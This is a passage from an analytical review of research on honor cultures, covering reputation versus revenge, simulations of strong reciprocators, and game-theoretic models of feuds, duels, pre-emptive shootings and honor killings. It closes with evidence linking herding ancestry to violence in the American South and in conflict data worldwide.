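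| Trait | Damage to reputation as a punishment, 128 societies | Revenge, 128 societies | Concern for reputation, 272 regions | Willingness to punish, 184 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | −18 points | +21 points | −0.16 SD | +0.24 SD |
| Reciprocity | +26 points | −20 points | +0.15 SD | −0.39 SD |
| Same morality for everyone | −17 points | not a prediction | −0.20 SD | not a prediction |
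| Honor beliefs | not a prediction | +19 points | not a prediction | +0.31 SD |

Every estimate has the predicted sign, and patience and reciprocity have opposite effects on gossip and revenge in both datasets. But some estimates are weaker than the table suggests. In the historical data, the effect of patience on reputation is significant only at the 10 percent level. In the regional data, reciprocity has a clear effect on reputation only after Otto controls for geography or colonial and earlier history.

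The data also show that societies can use both shunning and revenge. With all the controls included, societies that punished people by damaging their reputation were 20 percentage points more likely to practice revenge. Otto's model allows for this, since gossip raises the limit on revenge. The finding is harder to reconcile with Fouka and Schläpfer's assumption that a group keeps track of only one kind of behavior.

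### What folklore and surveys record

A person's reputation is what other people think of him because of what he did before, and it changes how they treat him. These datasets record the stories people tell, what anthropologists noticed, and what respondents say about themselves, but none of them measures those opinions or their effect on how people treat him.

Fouka and Schläpfer's folklore measure counts motifs about punishment in general, so a story in which a king or a god punishes a thief raises a society's score, even though it describes third-party enforcement rather than revenge. They also built a measure from ethnographic summaries of 304 societies, based on whether the summaries mention revenge in connection with conflict or social control. The correlation between the two measures was 0.22, which means that either one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other,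 so at least one of them is a poor guide to how much a society relies on revenge.

In his historical test, Otto measures honor beliefs by how much more often a society's folklore refers to revenge, aggression and anger than to forgiveness and mercy, and uses this to predict whether the society practices revenge. A positive result may show little more than that people who take revenge tell stories about it. His measure of damage to reputation comes from a study of how societies punished particular offenses, including cowardice in war. He therefore counts men losing their good name for failing to fight as evidence of a reputation for cooperation, though it is closer to a reputation for retaliation.

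The surveys have the same problem. Otto measures concern for reputation with a question about whether respondents resemble someone who always behaves properly and avoids doing anything people would say is wrong. In an honor culture, people would say it is wrong to leave an insult unanswered. A man could therefore answer yes because he wants to be known for fighting back or because he wants to be known for paying his debts.

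His survey measure of honor combines approval of violence between individuals with approval of the death penalty, which a state carries out, and with disapproval of divorce and casual sex. The measure still corresponds to other signs of honor, including how often relatives and partners kill women. The measure of willingness to punish comes from a survey that also asked about punishing people who are unfair to others. It may reflect anger unrelated to concern for reputation.

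These measures are therefore reasonable guides to how much people in a culture approve of revenge or dwell on it. They are much weaker evidence of whether people take revenge for the sake of their reputation, as both theories assume.

### Why honor cultures join courtesy to vengeance

Hernandez and colleagues point to evidence that kindness and vengefulness go together in honor cultures, although psychologists usually regard them as opposites. Personality tests, for example, treat people who cooperate willingly as more agreeable than those who quarrel readily. In experiments by Leung and Cohen, the Latino and white southern participants who most approved of honor-related violence also walked the furthest to repay a favor. Among southern presidents and members of Congress, those whose military service marked them as men of martial honor also had the highest ratings for integrity. In people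 from other backgrounds, virtue and violence were unrelated or negatively related.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this by simulating four types of people, who differ in whether they tend to cooperate and whether they tend to punish.

| Type | Inclined to cooperate | Inclined to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reciprocator | Yes | Yes |
| Truster | Yes | No |
| Exploitive egoist | No | Yes |
| Opportunist | No | No |

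Opportunists cheat when they can. When they meet someone who would punish them, they cooperate just enough to avoid punishment. Strong reciprocators are the honorable people in this model, since they deal fairly and take revenge on those who do not.

The next table shows the payoff to the type on the left. It assumes a gain of 2 from cooperation, a gain of 3 from cheating, and a harm of 4 from each punishment. It also assumes that opportunists who appease someone offer half of full cooperation and that a feud lasts three rounds. Hernandez and colleagues drew their values at random, but required the gain from cheating to exceed the gain from cooperation, and the harm from punishment to exceed both. Their full model also includes a basic gain from every meeting and occasional misunderstandings about who cheated.

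| | Meets strong reciprocator | Meets truster | Meets egoist | Meets opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong reciprocator** | 2 | 2 | −12 | 1 |
| **Truster** | 2 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| **Egoist** | −12 | 3 | −12 | 1.5 |
| **Opportunist** | 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |

An opportunist who meets a truster keeps what the truster invested, so he gains 3 and the truster loses 3. If he meets a strong reciprocator, he expects punishment and offers half of full cooperation, so each of them gains 1. A cooperative person who meets an opportunist therefore does better by 4 if he is ready to punish. Against an egoist he does worse, because the egoist strikes back and each side loses 4 in each of three rounds. With these numbers, strong reciprocators do better than trusters if opportunists are more than 2.25 times as common as egoists.

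Without opportunists, strong reciprocators have no advantage over trusters at all. They do equally well with cooperative people and worse with egoists.

In the simulation, each of the four types started with 1,200 agents. Agents who gained enough resources reproduced, and those who ran out died. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the final population was about 41 percent strong reciprocators, 33 percent opportunists, 19 percent trusters and 7 percent egoists. When Hernandez and colleagues left out the opportunists, strong reciprocators fell to 3.5 percent and trusters rose to 78.5 percent. When they left out the strong reciprocators, trusters almost disappeared and opportunists made up 71 percent. An independent programmer who rebuilt the main simulation without seeing the original code got similar shares.

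These shares produce the link between virtue and violence, because most of the surviving agents either cooperate and punish or do neither. In a single population with the average shares, the correlation between the two inclinations would be about 0.5, within the range of 0.2 to 0.6 that the studies found among people from honor cultures. The link comes from selection rather than from punishing making agents more cooperative. Agents that cooperate but do not punish do badly among opportunists, and agents that punish but do not cooperate get into feuds.

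In setting the simulation's payoffs, Hernandez and colleagues assume that an opportunist can recognize a person who would punish him, but the simulation does not explain how. This amounts to assuming that reputations for retaliation already work. If opportunists sometimes mistook strong reciprocators for trusters and cheated them, the strong reciprocators would have to carry out punishments that the payoff table omits. Hernandez and colleagues also assume that appeasement satisfies a man of honor, but one who demanded full respect would get into more disputes.

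#### Critical mass

The payoffs above suggest why a strategy might need a critical mass at the start, as Hernandez and colleagues found. In a population of only egoists and opportunists, the two do equally well when egoists make up one eighth of the population. A strong reciprocator who arrives alone then averages 0.875 × 1 − 0.125 × 12 = −0.625, while an opportunist averages about −0.19, so strong reciprocity does not spread. If strong reciprocators made up more than about 30 percent of the population, they would meet one another often enough to do better than opportunists from the start. A smaller group might also succeed, since its feuds would make egoists rarer.

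Hernandez and colleagues apply this idea to the settlers who came to the American South from the Scottish borderlands. If enough of them arrived together, their customs could have survived, whereas the customs of a few scattered families would have died out.

#### Voluntary and forced cooperation

Trusters cooperate without threats, unlike opportunists, who cooperate out of fear. A second simulation addressed this difference, and Hernandez and colleagues concluded that strict demands for cooperation and severe punishment can reduce how much people cooperate freely. This might help explain why volunteering and trust in strangers are less common in American states with more collectivist cultures (a correlation of −0.76), though many other differences between states could contribute.

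They also count their experiment with human participants as support for their account of opportunists. The experiment can show that people respond to these payoffs as the simulated agents do, but not that honor cultures arose this way, since real societies formed over generations and their members did not start out in equal groups of four types.

### Honor values in games with strangers

In *Honour, Competition and Cooperation across 13 Societies* (2025), Jin, Romano and colleagues had 3,371 people play two games for money with strangers from their own society. Nine of the 13 societies were around the Mediterranean, and the others were Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea.

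In the contest game, each player could invest money to try to take the other's. The player who invested more won whatever the other had not invested, and both lost their investments. In the cooperation game, two players paid into a common fund. If their payments totaled at least 12 units, each received 10, and if they totaled at least 16, each received 15. If the total was below 12, both lost what they had paid. Two players who each paid 8 did better than two who each paid 6, but a player who paid 8 got nothing back if the other paid only 3.

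Jin and colleagues also asked participants how strongly they held honor values and how common they thought these values were in their society. People who thought their society prized honor competed harder and also cooperated more. The same pattern held across societies. Egyptians, who saw honor values as most common, invested 69 percent in the contest and 67 percent in the common fund, compared with 62 and 61 percent for Americans, who saw them as least common. Across the 13 societies' averages, perceived honor norms correlate with competition at about 0.6 and with cooperation at about 0.7. Lebanon was one exception, as people there saw strong honor norms but invested less than average in both games.

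These results are evidence against the idea that honor makes people bad partners for strangers, but they do not contradict Fouka and Schläpfer's prediction, because all the strangers came from the same society. The cooperation game also differs from a prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish player should pay 8 if he expects his partner to.

Personal values had more mixed effects. People who cared about defending their family's reputation made more effort to coordinate, while those who valued self-promotion and retaliation made less. The second result conflicts with the link between kindness and vengefulness that Hernandez and colleagues set out to explain, in which the people readiest to take revenge should also be the most cooperative. The results may differ because Leung and Cohen's participants were repaying a favor, whereas Jin and colleagues' participants had to risk money on a stranger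 who had done nothing for them yet. The measure of individual honor also combines retaliation with self-promotion, so the lower effort may come from people who value self-promotion rather than retaliation.

The question about what a society prizes measures something closer to reputation than folklore does, because it asks people what they believe their neighbors value. But the players could not punish a partner, refuse to play with him or learn how he had treated others, so those who valued retaliating against cheats or would normally have avoided them could do neither.

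## Feuds, pre-emptive attacks, duels and honor killings

Deterrence poorly explains much of the violence that people commit in the name of honor. When deterrence works, a thief who expects the owner to strike back leaves the cattle alone, and nobody has to fight. But feuding families keep attacking each other even though each attack provokes another, and men shoot rivals who have not yet harmed them. European aristocrats fought duels even though the law protected their estates, and in some societies families kill their own daughters and sisters.

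In *Honor and Violence*, Thrasher and Handfield (2018) try to explain most of this violence with two ideas. Revenge, which targets an outsider, shows other outsiders that the group is dangerous to attack. Violence against a member of one's own group, which they call purification, shows outsiders that the rest of the group can be trusted.

### Feuds and the status of not being proven weak

In Selten's chain store game, a reputation for retaliation is worthless if everyone knows which challenge will be the last. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson solved this problem in 1982, and Thrasher and Handfield apply their solution to feuds. Such a reputation can have value even when the last challenge is known, as long as a few families are tough, meaning that they would rather fight than submit, and outsiders cannot tell which.

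| | Challenger gets | Weak family gets | Tough family gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | a | a |
| Challenge, family submits | b | 0 | −1 |
| Challenge, family fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a family faces ten challengers in turn, and everyone knows there are only ten. One family in ten is tough, b is 0.5 and a is 2. Thrasher and Handfield put a below 1, so that a weak family needs more than one challenger to stay away to make up for a fight, but the larger number keeps the arithmetic short. A challenger gains 0.5 if the family submits and loses 0.5 if it fights, so he stays away if he thinks a fight is more likely than not.

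If weak families always submitted, a challenger would face only a 10 percent chance of a fight. But a weak family that submits reveals its weakness, and every later challenger will take advantage of it, so it may fight to keep them uncertain. In equilibrium the first seven challengers stay away, and if one of the first six came anyway, even a weak family would certainly fight him. The eighth challenger comes. By then a weak family has so few challengers left to deter that it fights with probability 1/3, which makes the overall chance of a fight 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 40 percent. If the family fights him, the ninth challenger raises his estimate of the chance that it is tough from 10 percent to 0.1/0.4 = 25 percent.

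So weak families behave like tough ones until near the end, and nine tenths of the families with a fearsome reputation are in fact weak. Honor in this model is the status of not yet having been proven weak. A family can lose it quickly and almost never earn it back. Thrasher and Handfield think this is why people in honor cultures often describe honor as something that only declines. In William Miller's study of saga Iceland, men believed they never quite matched their great-grandfathers. The model also fits Diego Gambetta's account of prisons, where inmates test each newcomer with a small theft or assault and class him as a fighter or a victim.

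In a feud, both families have a reputation to protect. If the retaliation against the challenger puts his own family's honor in doubt, that family has to retaliate too, which puts the other family's honor in doubt again. The families take turns attacking because only one of them has anything to prove at any given moment. Thrasher and Handfield contrast this with a fight over land, which they would expect either to grow into a war or to die out. A feud can go on for years at about the same level because each attack repairs a reputation but wins no territory.

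This explains well why the sides alternate, but the Kreps-Wilson game does not produce this alternation, because its challengers have no reputations and never strike back. The game also predicts peace for most of its length, since the threat deters challengers. In a feud the threats have failed, so a model of feuds also needs something that starts the violence and keeps restarting it.

The game also treats a family as a single player. In a real family, every cousin benefits if somebody avenges the insult, but the avenger may die, so each would rather someone else did it. Thrasher and Handfield argue that shame overcomes this reluctance. Among the Pathan of the Afghan borderlands, a man who breaks the code faces ostracism, and everyone else is obliged to take part in it. Ethnographers also report that men often go to kill reluctantly, because they fear what their relatives will say if they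 don't. At least for these killings, this conflicts with Frank's account of the hot temper, since a man who acts to escape disgrace can be calm.

### One mistaken accusation

A feud can start by mistake even when both sides follow the rules of honor. For example, a cow wanders off and falls into a ravine. Her owner thinks the family across the valley stole her and beats one of its sons in retaliation. The family knows it stole nothing, so it sees an unprovoked attack, which it must answer or lose its standing.

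If each attack provokes retaliation with probability r, the beating leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) attacks, counting the beating itself. That makes two attacks if victims retaliate half the time, ten if they retaliate 90 percent of the time, and twenty if they retaliate 95 percent of the time. The readiness to retaliate that deters thieves also lengthens feuds that start by mistake. If the chance of such a mistake is 5 percent a year, two families have a 40 percent chance of at least one within a decade. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 then adds about half an attack per year from mistakes alone, so it reduces violence only if it deters more than half an attack per year.

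*Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (James Fearon and David Laitin, 1996) describes two ways in which members of different groups can keep the peace without a state. In a spiral equilibrium, everyone expects a quarrel between two people to spread quickly to the rest of both groups, and fear of this deters individuals from wronging each other. In an in-group policing equilibrium, people ignore a wrong by a member of the other group and leave it to the offender's group to punish him.

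Under in-group policing, the owner of the lost cow takes his complaint to the family across the valley. That family knows where its son was that night, or can find out more easily than a stranger could. If he is innocent, the matter ends there, and if he is guilty, his family punishes him. Either way, no outsider has attacked the family, so it has nothing to avenge. Under the spiral rule, a false accusation sets off the cycle of retaliation that people feared.

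This kind of policing can fail because a family has a strong incentive to lie for its son. The owner can't see inside the household, so he can't tell an honest family's denial from that of a family of thieves. Such policing therefore probably works best where the punishment is public, or where the group would lose business if outsiders stopped believing it. Thrasher and Handfield give the example of American prison gangs, which David Skarbek has studied. Each gang is held responsible for its members' conduct, so it watches them closely and forbids violence that it has not authorized. Medieval merchants used a similar system of collective responsibility.

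Fearon and Laitin add that peaceful relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence. Anyone who studies only feuds will miss the many accusations that did not lead to one because the accused man's uncles dealt with him.

### Striking first out of fear

The attacks described so far followed a real or perceived wrong, but some people strike before anything has happened. Newark, New Jersey, had 58 murders in 2000 and 105 in 2006. At the national rate, it would have had 16. In *Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones*, O'Flaherty and Sethi (2010) found that gun murders there rose from 41 to 84 between 2000 and 2007, while the number of shootings fell slightly. Attackers fired more shots per incident, used heavier guns and aimed better. About three quarters of the rise in gun murders, measured in logarithms, came from a higher chance that a gunshot victim would die.

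Their explanation is that many people in Newark killed to avoid being killed. In their model, two people have a dispute, and each privately knows how much he would lose by killing, counting prison and conscience. A few people would gain from it. Each can go unarmed, carry a weapon that kills with probability 0.2, or give up 1 unit of payoff for a way of killing that works with probability 0.6, which could mean a better gun or more practice. Chance decides who shoots first, and if the first shooter misses, the other shoots back. A person who dies loses 20 units.

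Suppose a man thinks that an opponent's shot would kill him with probability 0.18, allowing for the chance that the opponent is unarmed. Carrying the cheaper weapon lowers his risk of death from 18 to about 16 percent, because he may hit the other man first. That reduction is worth 0.36 to him. But he would also kill his opponent about 18 percent of the time, so he arms himself if killing would lower his payoff by less than about 2. If the probability is 0.6 instead of 0.18, he arms himself even if killing would lower his payoff by 8.5, so greater fear of others makes him more dangerous to them.

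If the cost of killing averages 1.03 with a standard deviation of 1, this loop can settle into either a calm or a violent state.

| | Calm state | Violent state |
|---|---|---|
| People with any weapon | 83% | nearly all |
| People with the more lethal weapon | 4% | nearly all |
| Average shots per dispute | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Disputes that end in a death | 33% | 84% |

Deaths rise steeply while the number of shots fired falls, as happened in Newark, because people who are killed can't shoot back. Even in the calm state, most people who carry guns do so out of fear. Only 15 percent of people would carry a weapon if they were sure that the other side was unarmed.

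If the average cost of killing drops from 1.03 to 1.02, the calm state disappears and the city moves to the violent one. Raising the cost back to 1.03 does not restore calm, because everyone is now armed against everyone else. O'Flaherty and Sethi suggest that several small failures, including disorder in the prosecutor's office and a shrinking police department, caused such a shift in Newark.

A reputation for violence can endanger a man who is already in a dispute. A cattle thief can avoid a dangerous owner by robbing someone else, but a man who believes his opponent will shoot is in danger even if he stays at home, and he can reduce the danger by shooting first. The people in the model don't know whom they are facing, but its payoffs imply that a man known to carry the deadlier weapon gives his opponent the strongest reason to arm and attack. Deterrence also requires that someone survive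 to retaliate. Feuding families are better protected in this respect than lone gunmen, because a dead man's brothers can still retaliate.

The evidence for fear is indirect, because O'Flaherty and Sethi did not measure what people expected their opponents to do. The rise in deadliness agrees with the model, but it would also have followed if people had wanted to kill each other more often or had bought better guns for other reasons. O'Flaherty and Sethi point out that killings over disputes rose from 3 in 2000 to 36 in 2006. But police listed no known motive for 27 of the 58 murders in 2000 and 11 of the 105 in 2006, so part of that increase may only mean that detectives recorded more motives.

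### Fighting for a name on the street

Fear can also lead people to fight in order to be feared. Silverman (2002), in *Street Crime and Street Culture*, asks why young people in poor neighborhoods rob and assault one another when richer victims have more to steal and are less likely to resist. His model divides people into street, decent and weak types, the first two named with words that Philadelphia residents used when talking to Elijah Anderson. Street types gain G by attacking someone who gives in, but lose L more by fighting a violent person than by giving in to one. Decent types lose by any act of violence. Weak types never fight.

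Without reputations, only the street types attack, and all of them do so as long as they make up less than G/(G + L) of the population. With G = 2 and L = 3, that limit is 40 percent. Halving G, their gain from an attack, lowers the limit to 25 percent, so if they are 20 percent of the population, they all still attack.

Reputations make street types less violent toward one another, because they recognize each other and sometimes hold back. But reputations also give a decent man a reason to fight. If his neighbors take him for a street type, they will leave him alone, and he may think several years of peace worth one fight. On average, violence is worth less to older residents, because more of them already have a street reputation, and a decent man who has one can stop fighting. In the model, news of violence spreads only if both sides fought, so a decent man gains no reputation by attacking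 someone who gives in. He has to pick someone who looks dangerous, whereas a street type looks for someone who will give in. Silverman suggests that something like honor emerges here without anybody having valued it beforehand.

A small group that enjoys violence can thus draw a much larger group into it. In the 2004 published version, Silverman concludes that the harm from this outweighs the social benefits of street reputations. The herder, by contrast, protected himself without threatening anyone who left his cattle alone. Street violence differs because bystanders learn that two men fought but not who started it, so an attack builds the same reputation as self-defense.

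People may also fight in public because they want their friends' admiration, whether or not it makes them safer. The economist Robert Dur and others have modeled criminal subcultures this way, treating crimes as proof of toughness to one's peers. Silverman's finding that the value of violence declines with age could reflect either motive, since the young may also care more about what their friends think.

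### Do tough classmates deter violence?

Windzio and Baier's survey of school pupils in Germany bears on whether widespread honor norms deter or multiply violence. About 16 percent of the pupils had hit or kicked another pupil on purpose, or extorted money or belongings, in the previous semester. Pupils strongly committed to honor norms were more likely to be violent than weakly committed ones, by 7.9 percentage points in classes where few pupils approved of violent retaliation and by 5.8 points in classes where many did.

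Windzio and Baier interpret the smaller gap as deterrence, but their published coefficients suggest another explanation. With their control variables included, a strongly committed pupil has about the same odds of being violent in either kind of class. For a weakly committed pupil, the odds are about 30 percent higher in the tough class. The gap shrinks because weakly committed pupils fight more, while strongly committed pupils hardly hold back. Silverman's decent types would behave this way, and so would pupils who hit first out of fear.

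Among boys alone, the change in the gap is too small to distinguish from chance. The overall pattern also gives little support to the idea that violence falls once enough people share a commitment to honor. According to the estimates, if commitment in an average class rose to the highest class average in the data, the share of violent pupils would rise from 16 to 27 percent. Windzio and Baier calculate that deterrence would bring the share back down to 16 percent only if average commitment reached 2.73, which is above their scale's maximum of 1.96.

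### Why aristocrats fought duels

Dueling was widespread in Europe from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, mostly among aristocrats. Their property was fairly secure, so the herder's reason for violence hardly applied to them. Thrasher and Handfield adopt an explanation that the economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed proposed in 2006. Political offices went to people with the right connections, but patrons could not easily tell who belonged to their circle and would be loyal to it. Allen and Reed call this hidden quality social capital. A man with a lot of it stood to gain enough from patronage that he would risk his life in a duel to remain eligible for it, while an outsider stood to gain less, so he declined the duel and gave up competing.

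An example with invented numbers shows how such a screen works. Suppose a duelist dies one time in ten and each man values his life, apart from any office, at 450. A man who refuses to duel gets no patronage. If patronage is worth P to him, he should fight when 0.9 × P is more than 0.1 × 450, that is, when P is above 50. An insider who expects 80 from patronage accepts, and an intruder who expects 30 refuses.

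This explains several features of dueling that would be odd in a contest of strength. Duelists used inaccurate pistols, which made the outcome depend more on chance. With accurate ones, a good shot could have passed the test whatever his connections. Seconds helped to keep the risk equal. The insult could be trivial because it only provided the occasion for the duel. Allen and Reed also point out that dueling declined as governments began to appoint officials on merit, when there was no longer a patronage network to protect.

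The screen fails if insiders have more to live for. If the insider in the example valued his life at 900, he would fight only if P were above 100, so he would refuse. Aristocrats had estates and titles, so this is a serious possibility, though men with good prospects did fight. The timing of the decline is also weak evidence, since much else changed in Europe over the same period, including the law and attitudes toward religion and rank.

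A court that protected a landowner's estate might have done little if someone called him a liar, so he might have dueled to discourage further insults. This would still be deterrence, but to protect his reputation rather than his cattle. The use of inaccurate pistols is some evidence against this explanation, because a man who wanted to deter insults would prefer a weapon he could master. But showing that he was willing to face a pistol may have been enough to deter them.

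### Honor killings as a signal to other families

In an honor killing, relatives murder someone, nearly always a woman, whom they believe to have broken the community's sexual rules. Deterring others in the family may be part of the motive, but Thrasher and Handfield note that many societies have strict sexual rules and few enforce them by killing. A family could also keep a murder secret from outsiders if it were meant only to frighten sisters and cousins, but in most reported cases the killers wanted the neighbors to know.

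They propose that the killing is a signal to families who might marry into the woman's family. Where honor killings are common, marriage is among the most important bargains a family makes, and divorce is difficult. Families can see whether a man is rich, but the groom's family can't see whether a woman has kept to the rules. A scandal about one daughter also casts doubt on her sisters and cousins.

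In the model, a family gains 1 from its remaining daughter's marriage if she has kept to the rules. If she has broken them, it gains less, say 0.6, because the marriage may collapse when the truth comes out. Killing the relative in the scandal subtracts c from the family's gain, where c is the loss as the family's decision-makers feel it. Without a killing, the groom's family refuses the match and the daughter's family gets 0.

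If c is 0.8, a family of the first kind nets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 by killing, so it kills. A family of the other kind would net 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so it does not. The groom's family can then tell them apart. This works only if c lies between the two gains, 0.6 and 1. If c were 0.5, both kinds of family would kill, and the groom's family would learn nothing from the murder. If c were above 1, neither would kill. Thrasher and Handfield argue that the punishment is out of all proportion to the offense because a milder signal would not be believed.

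If hidden conduct rarely came to light, the second family's gain would be close to 1, and hardly any cost would deter one kind of family but not the other. Thrasher and Handfield therefore suggest that stronger privacy rights, for example against the virginity tests reported from Turkey, might make honor killings less useful as signals. In the model, however, privacy could also lead every family to kill, if the cost is below what both kinds of family gain.

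Whether the custom benefits even the surviving families depends on how suspicious grooms are. Suppose the groom's family gets 1 from marrying him to a bride who has followed the rules, 0 from marrying him to one who has not, and 0.5 from refusing the marriage.

| Share of brides who kept to the rules | Signals? | Groom's family | Bride's family, rules kept | Bride's family, rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
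| 40% | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | Yes | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 60% | No | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

At 40 percent, grooms refuse everyone unless they see a signal, so the signal makes some marriages possible and leaves no family worse off. At 60 percent, they would accept everyone without a signal, and the signal helps them but harms the brides' families. These payoffs don't include the woman who is killed, so when Thrasher and Handfield call the signal an improvement for everyone in a suspicious environment, "everyone" means the families.

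The model depends heavily on the assumption that all families lose equally from a killing. A father who cares little for his daughter loses less by her death. If his loss is 0.5, he will kill her even if his other daughters have broken the rules, and the neighbors will learn little from the murder except that he is heartless. Families could also send a signal by giving up something other than a life, such as money. Thrasher and Handfield answer that punishment also deters other relatives, and that murder removes the person whose conduct caused the doubt. They concede that nobody knows how extreme the typical response is. Some families hide the offense, and others may injure or confine the woman without anyone reporting it.

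Gideon Kressel argued in 1981 that families with a settled place at the top or bottom of society are far less likely to commit honor killings than middle-class families that are socially mobile. This fits the marriage explanation fairly well, because mobile families have the most to gain or lose from a match. But a rising family may also be more anxious about its reputation in general, so the finding does not show that marriage is the reason.

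### Where the theft model applies

All of these explanations find a use for violence that looks senseless, and such explanations are easy to construct after the fact. Thrasher and Handfield define purification as violence against a member of one's own group in response to that member's conduct. They acknowledge that a duel over an insult looks like revenge by this definition, but they class it with purification because their theory expects revenge norms where property is insecure, and aristocrats' property was secure. They also allow that a custom may outlive its usefulness, which is plausible. But a theory that is compatible with honor killings both where the signal is useful and where it no longer is needs an independent way to tell the two situations apart.

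Each explanation does imply something that researchers could look for and fail to find.

| Case | Finding that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|
| Feuds | Families that let a killing pass suffer no more attacks afterwards than families that avenged it |
| Pre-emptive attacks | People who expect an attack are no more likely to arm themselves than others in similar disputes |
| Duels | Men with nothing to gain from patronage accepted challenges as readily as men who depended on it |
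| Honor killings | Relatives' marriage prospects are no better after a killing than after a scandal that the family left unpunished |

The theft model fits feuds best. Feuds involve the same threat to outsiders and also depend on what people hear, although the model needs additions for relatives who share a name and for mistakes about who did what. The model only partly fits street violence. People there want to be left alone, but they can achieve this by attacking as well as by defending themselves, so the reputation that protects one man endangers his neighbors.

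Pre-emptive killing needs a different model, because people who fear an attack strike first and so cause the violence they wanted to prevent. For honor killings, and for duels if Allen and Reed are right, the audience is people who might offer a marriage or an office and want evidence of loyalty or obedience. Better protection against thieves would therefore do little to end either practice. It would help more if fathers and patrons had another way to tell whom they could trust, or stopped caring about the qualities the violence was supposed to prove.

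## Whether herding societies are more given to revenge

If a reputation for retaliation is most useful to people whose wealth is in livestock, which thieves can drive away, herders should take revenge more often than farmers in similar circumstances. In a study published in 1971, the anthropologist Robert Edgerton compared herders and farmers in four East African peoples, the Hehe, Kamba, Pokot and Sebei. He questioned members of one herding and one farming community from each people about their values and temperament. The two communities lived some distance apart. Herders from different peoples answered many questions similarly, and they seemed more aggressive, independent and self-reliant than the farmers.

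The design is good because herders and farmers of the same people share much of their background. But eight communities are few, and families may have moved to the kind of community that suited their temperament. It is also unclear whether the difference comes from the herders or the farmers. Edgerton's teacher, Walter Goldschmidt, argued that farmers hold back their anger because they are tied to their land and depend on their neighbors for harvesting and defense. Herders might then be quicker to anger simply because they can walk away from a quarrel, whether or not anger protects their cattle.

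Linquist (2016), in *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?*, separates two claims that the herding hypothesis combines: that herding produces honor norms, and that growing up with such norms makes a man quick to answer an insult. The best-known American evidence concerns the second claim and has little bearing on the first.

### The American South

In the mid-1990s, about half of the American homicides for which police could find a cause grew out of an argument or some other conflict. White Southerners have a higher homicide rate than white Northerners only in killings of this kind. Poverty alone does not easily explain this difference, because it should also lead to more deadly robberies. Heat explains it better, since hot weather might shorten tempers without making people more likely to rob.

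Southern institutions may have sustained the norms after herding became less important. Cohen and colleagues cite an observer who wrote in 1934 that juries in much of the South would not convict a killer of murder if the victim had insulted him and he had given fair warning. In the cattle model, such juries remove a penalty that could deter revenge. In later field experiments, southern employers and media were less inclined than northern ones to condemn violence in defense of honor.

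The insult experiments tested whether the norms affect individual men. The first compared 42 Northerners with 41 Southerners, who had spent an average of 87 percent of their lives in the South. Two observers, who did not know where each man came from, rated how angry and how amused he looked after the accomplice insulted him. Their ratings correlated at only 0.57 for anger and 0.52 for amusement, so each rating was only a rough guide. The men then did tasks that could reveal hostile thoughts, such as completing the fragment "gu_", which can become "gun" or "gum", and finishing a story in which a man at a party keeps making passes at someone else's fiancée. Across the three experiments, aggressive thoughts came more readily to insulted Southerners than to insulted Northerners.

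To find enough Southerners, the researchers widened their definition of the South, and by the third experiment it included Kansas and Colorado. They reasonably argue that this should have weakened the contrast. A more serious limitation for the herding hypothesis is that the experiments compared regions. Students from old cattle districts and old cotton districts all counted as Southerners, so the results can't show which livelihood the norms came from.

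Kim and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis*, looked for the same reaction in arguments on a Reddit forum. They inferred where users lived from accounts with matching names on X, which worked for about 3 percent of users, and had a language model identify personal attacks. Southerners attacked others about as often as non-Southerners and were equally likely to reply when attacked. Among those who replied, Southerners attacked back 25 percent of the time on average and the others 21 percent. This is a small difference in how readily people trade insults when doing so has almost no consequences for them. The study did not measure violence and has no bearing on herding.

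To test whether herding lies behind Southern violence, researchers have to compare places within the South. *Socio-Ecological Roots of Cultures of Honor* (Uskul and Cross, 2020) reviews these comparisons, which have produced conflicting results. Two studies found substantially higher homicide rates among white men in historically herding areas than in farming areas. A third used the number of Presbyterian churches in 1850 as a sign of Scots-Irish settlement. Among areas where agriculture was mostly related to herding, those with more churches had more argument-related killings between 1983 and 1998. Pauline Grosjean also found more homicides by white men where Scots-Irish immigrants had settled.

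But Chu and colleagues found no remaining relationship between herding areas and white male homicide after controlling for how poverty was distributed among whites. Two other studies also failed to support the herding explanation. Dry or hilly land that suits cattle better than crops may keep people poor, and poverty may lead to the killings. Controlling for poverty would then hide part of herding's effect, but that part would work through poverty rather than honor, so it would not support the hypothesis unless honor norms themselves make people poor.

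The South could still have an honor culture despite these results. Families move, and norms that began among herders could have spread to neighboring farmers long ago, which would blur differences between districts. But a hypothesis that can explain both a difference between districts and the lack of one gains little support from either. Uskul and Cross mention the suggestion that more direct historical measures of herding would give a fairer test.

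### Herding ancestry and armed conflict

*Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* (Cao, Enke and colleagues, 2025) scores 1,127 ethnic groups around the world on how much of their living came from herds before industrialization. A group that got 40 percent of its living from cattle scores 0.4. Pigs do not count, because they do not have to be taken out to open pasture, where thieves can reach them. The average score is 0.14, and only about one group in twenty scores above 0.5.

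They then matched these peoples to about 7,000 present-day language groups and counted the conflict events on each group's land from 1989 to 2016. An event is an organized use of force that killed at least one person. They compared only groups in the same country, so differences in national wealth or government cannot explain the results.

Groups with more herding in their past have more conflict. A herding score one standard deviation higher, or about 15 percentage points of a group's livelihood, goes with a tenth of a standard deviation more conflict. For a group with many conflict events, that is roughly 15 percent more events. The association is about the same whether or not an agent of the state, such as a soldier or policeman, takes part. A man killing the policeman who wronged his brother would count as an event involving a state agent. Most such events are small. Half kill no more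 than two people, and 82 percent last a single day.

The association hardly changes when Cao and colleagues control for population density, ethnic divisions, rugged terrain, night-time lights as a sign of development, and the share of land used for herding today. It also remains when they control for religion and for whether the state excludes or discriminates against the group. Unmeasured differences would have to be more than four times as closely related to herding as the measured ones to account for the whole association. This is reassuring only if the measured differences are the relevant ones, and the local reach of the police, which is very important to the theory, is hard to measure.

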